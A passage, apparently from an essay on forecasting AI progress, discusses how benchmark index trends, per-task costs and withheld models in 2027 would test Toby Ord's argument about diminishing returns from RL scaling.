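| It halves, but AI speeds up research | 88% | 184 |
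| Compute contributes nothing more | 44% | 176 |

The first two results differ by only five points, less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company releasing its best model four months late could cause a difference that large, so a single score at the end of 2027 will not settle the matter unless it is far from the trend. A pace of about seven points a year throughout 2027, close to the rate before reasoning models, would be strong evidence for Ord's view. A pace of 14 or more would be evidence against it, especially if it continued after companies had used up the hundredfold increase in RL that he allowed for.

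Costs matter as much as scores in testing Ord's argument. If the index kept rising only because companies spent a growing share of the human cost on each task, he would be right that they were buying progress with inference, even with no slowdown on the chart. If the index kept rising at the same pace while that share stayed steady, his main argument would be much weaker. Results on work that a computer can't check would also help test his argument, because he expects RL to improve performance on such work least.

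The index could slow even if returns from compute had not fallen. Outsiders can score only the models that developers let them use, so the index could flatten because companies were holding back their best systems, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies or governments might also pause training for safety reasons. Outsiders could distinguish these cases from falling returns only if developers reported the compute and test scores of their unreleased models as well as the ones they sell.
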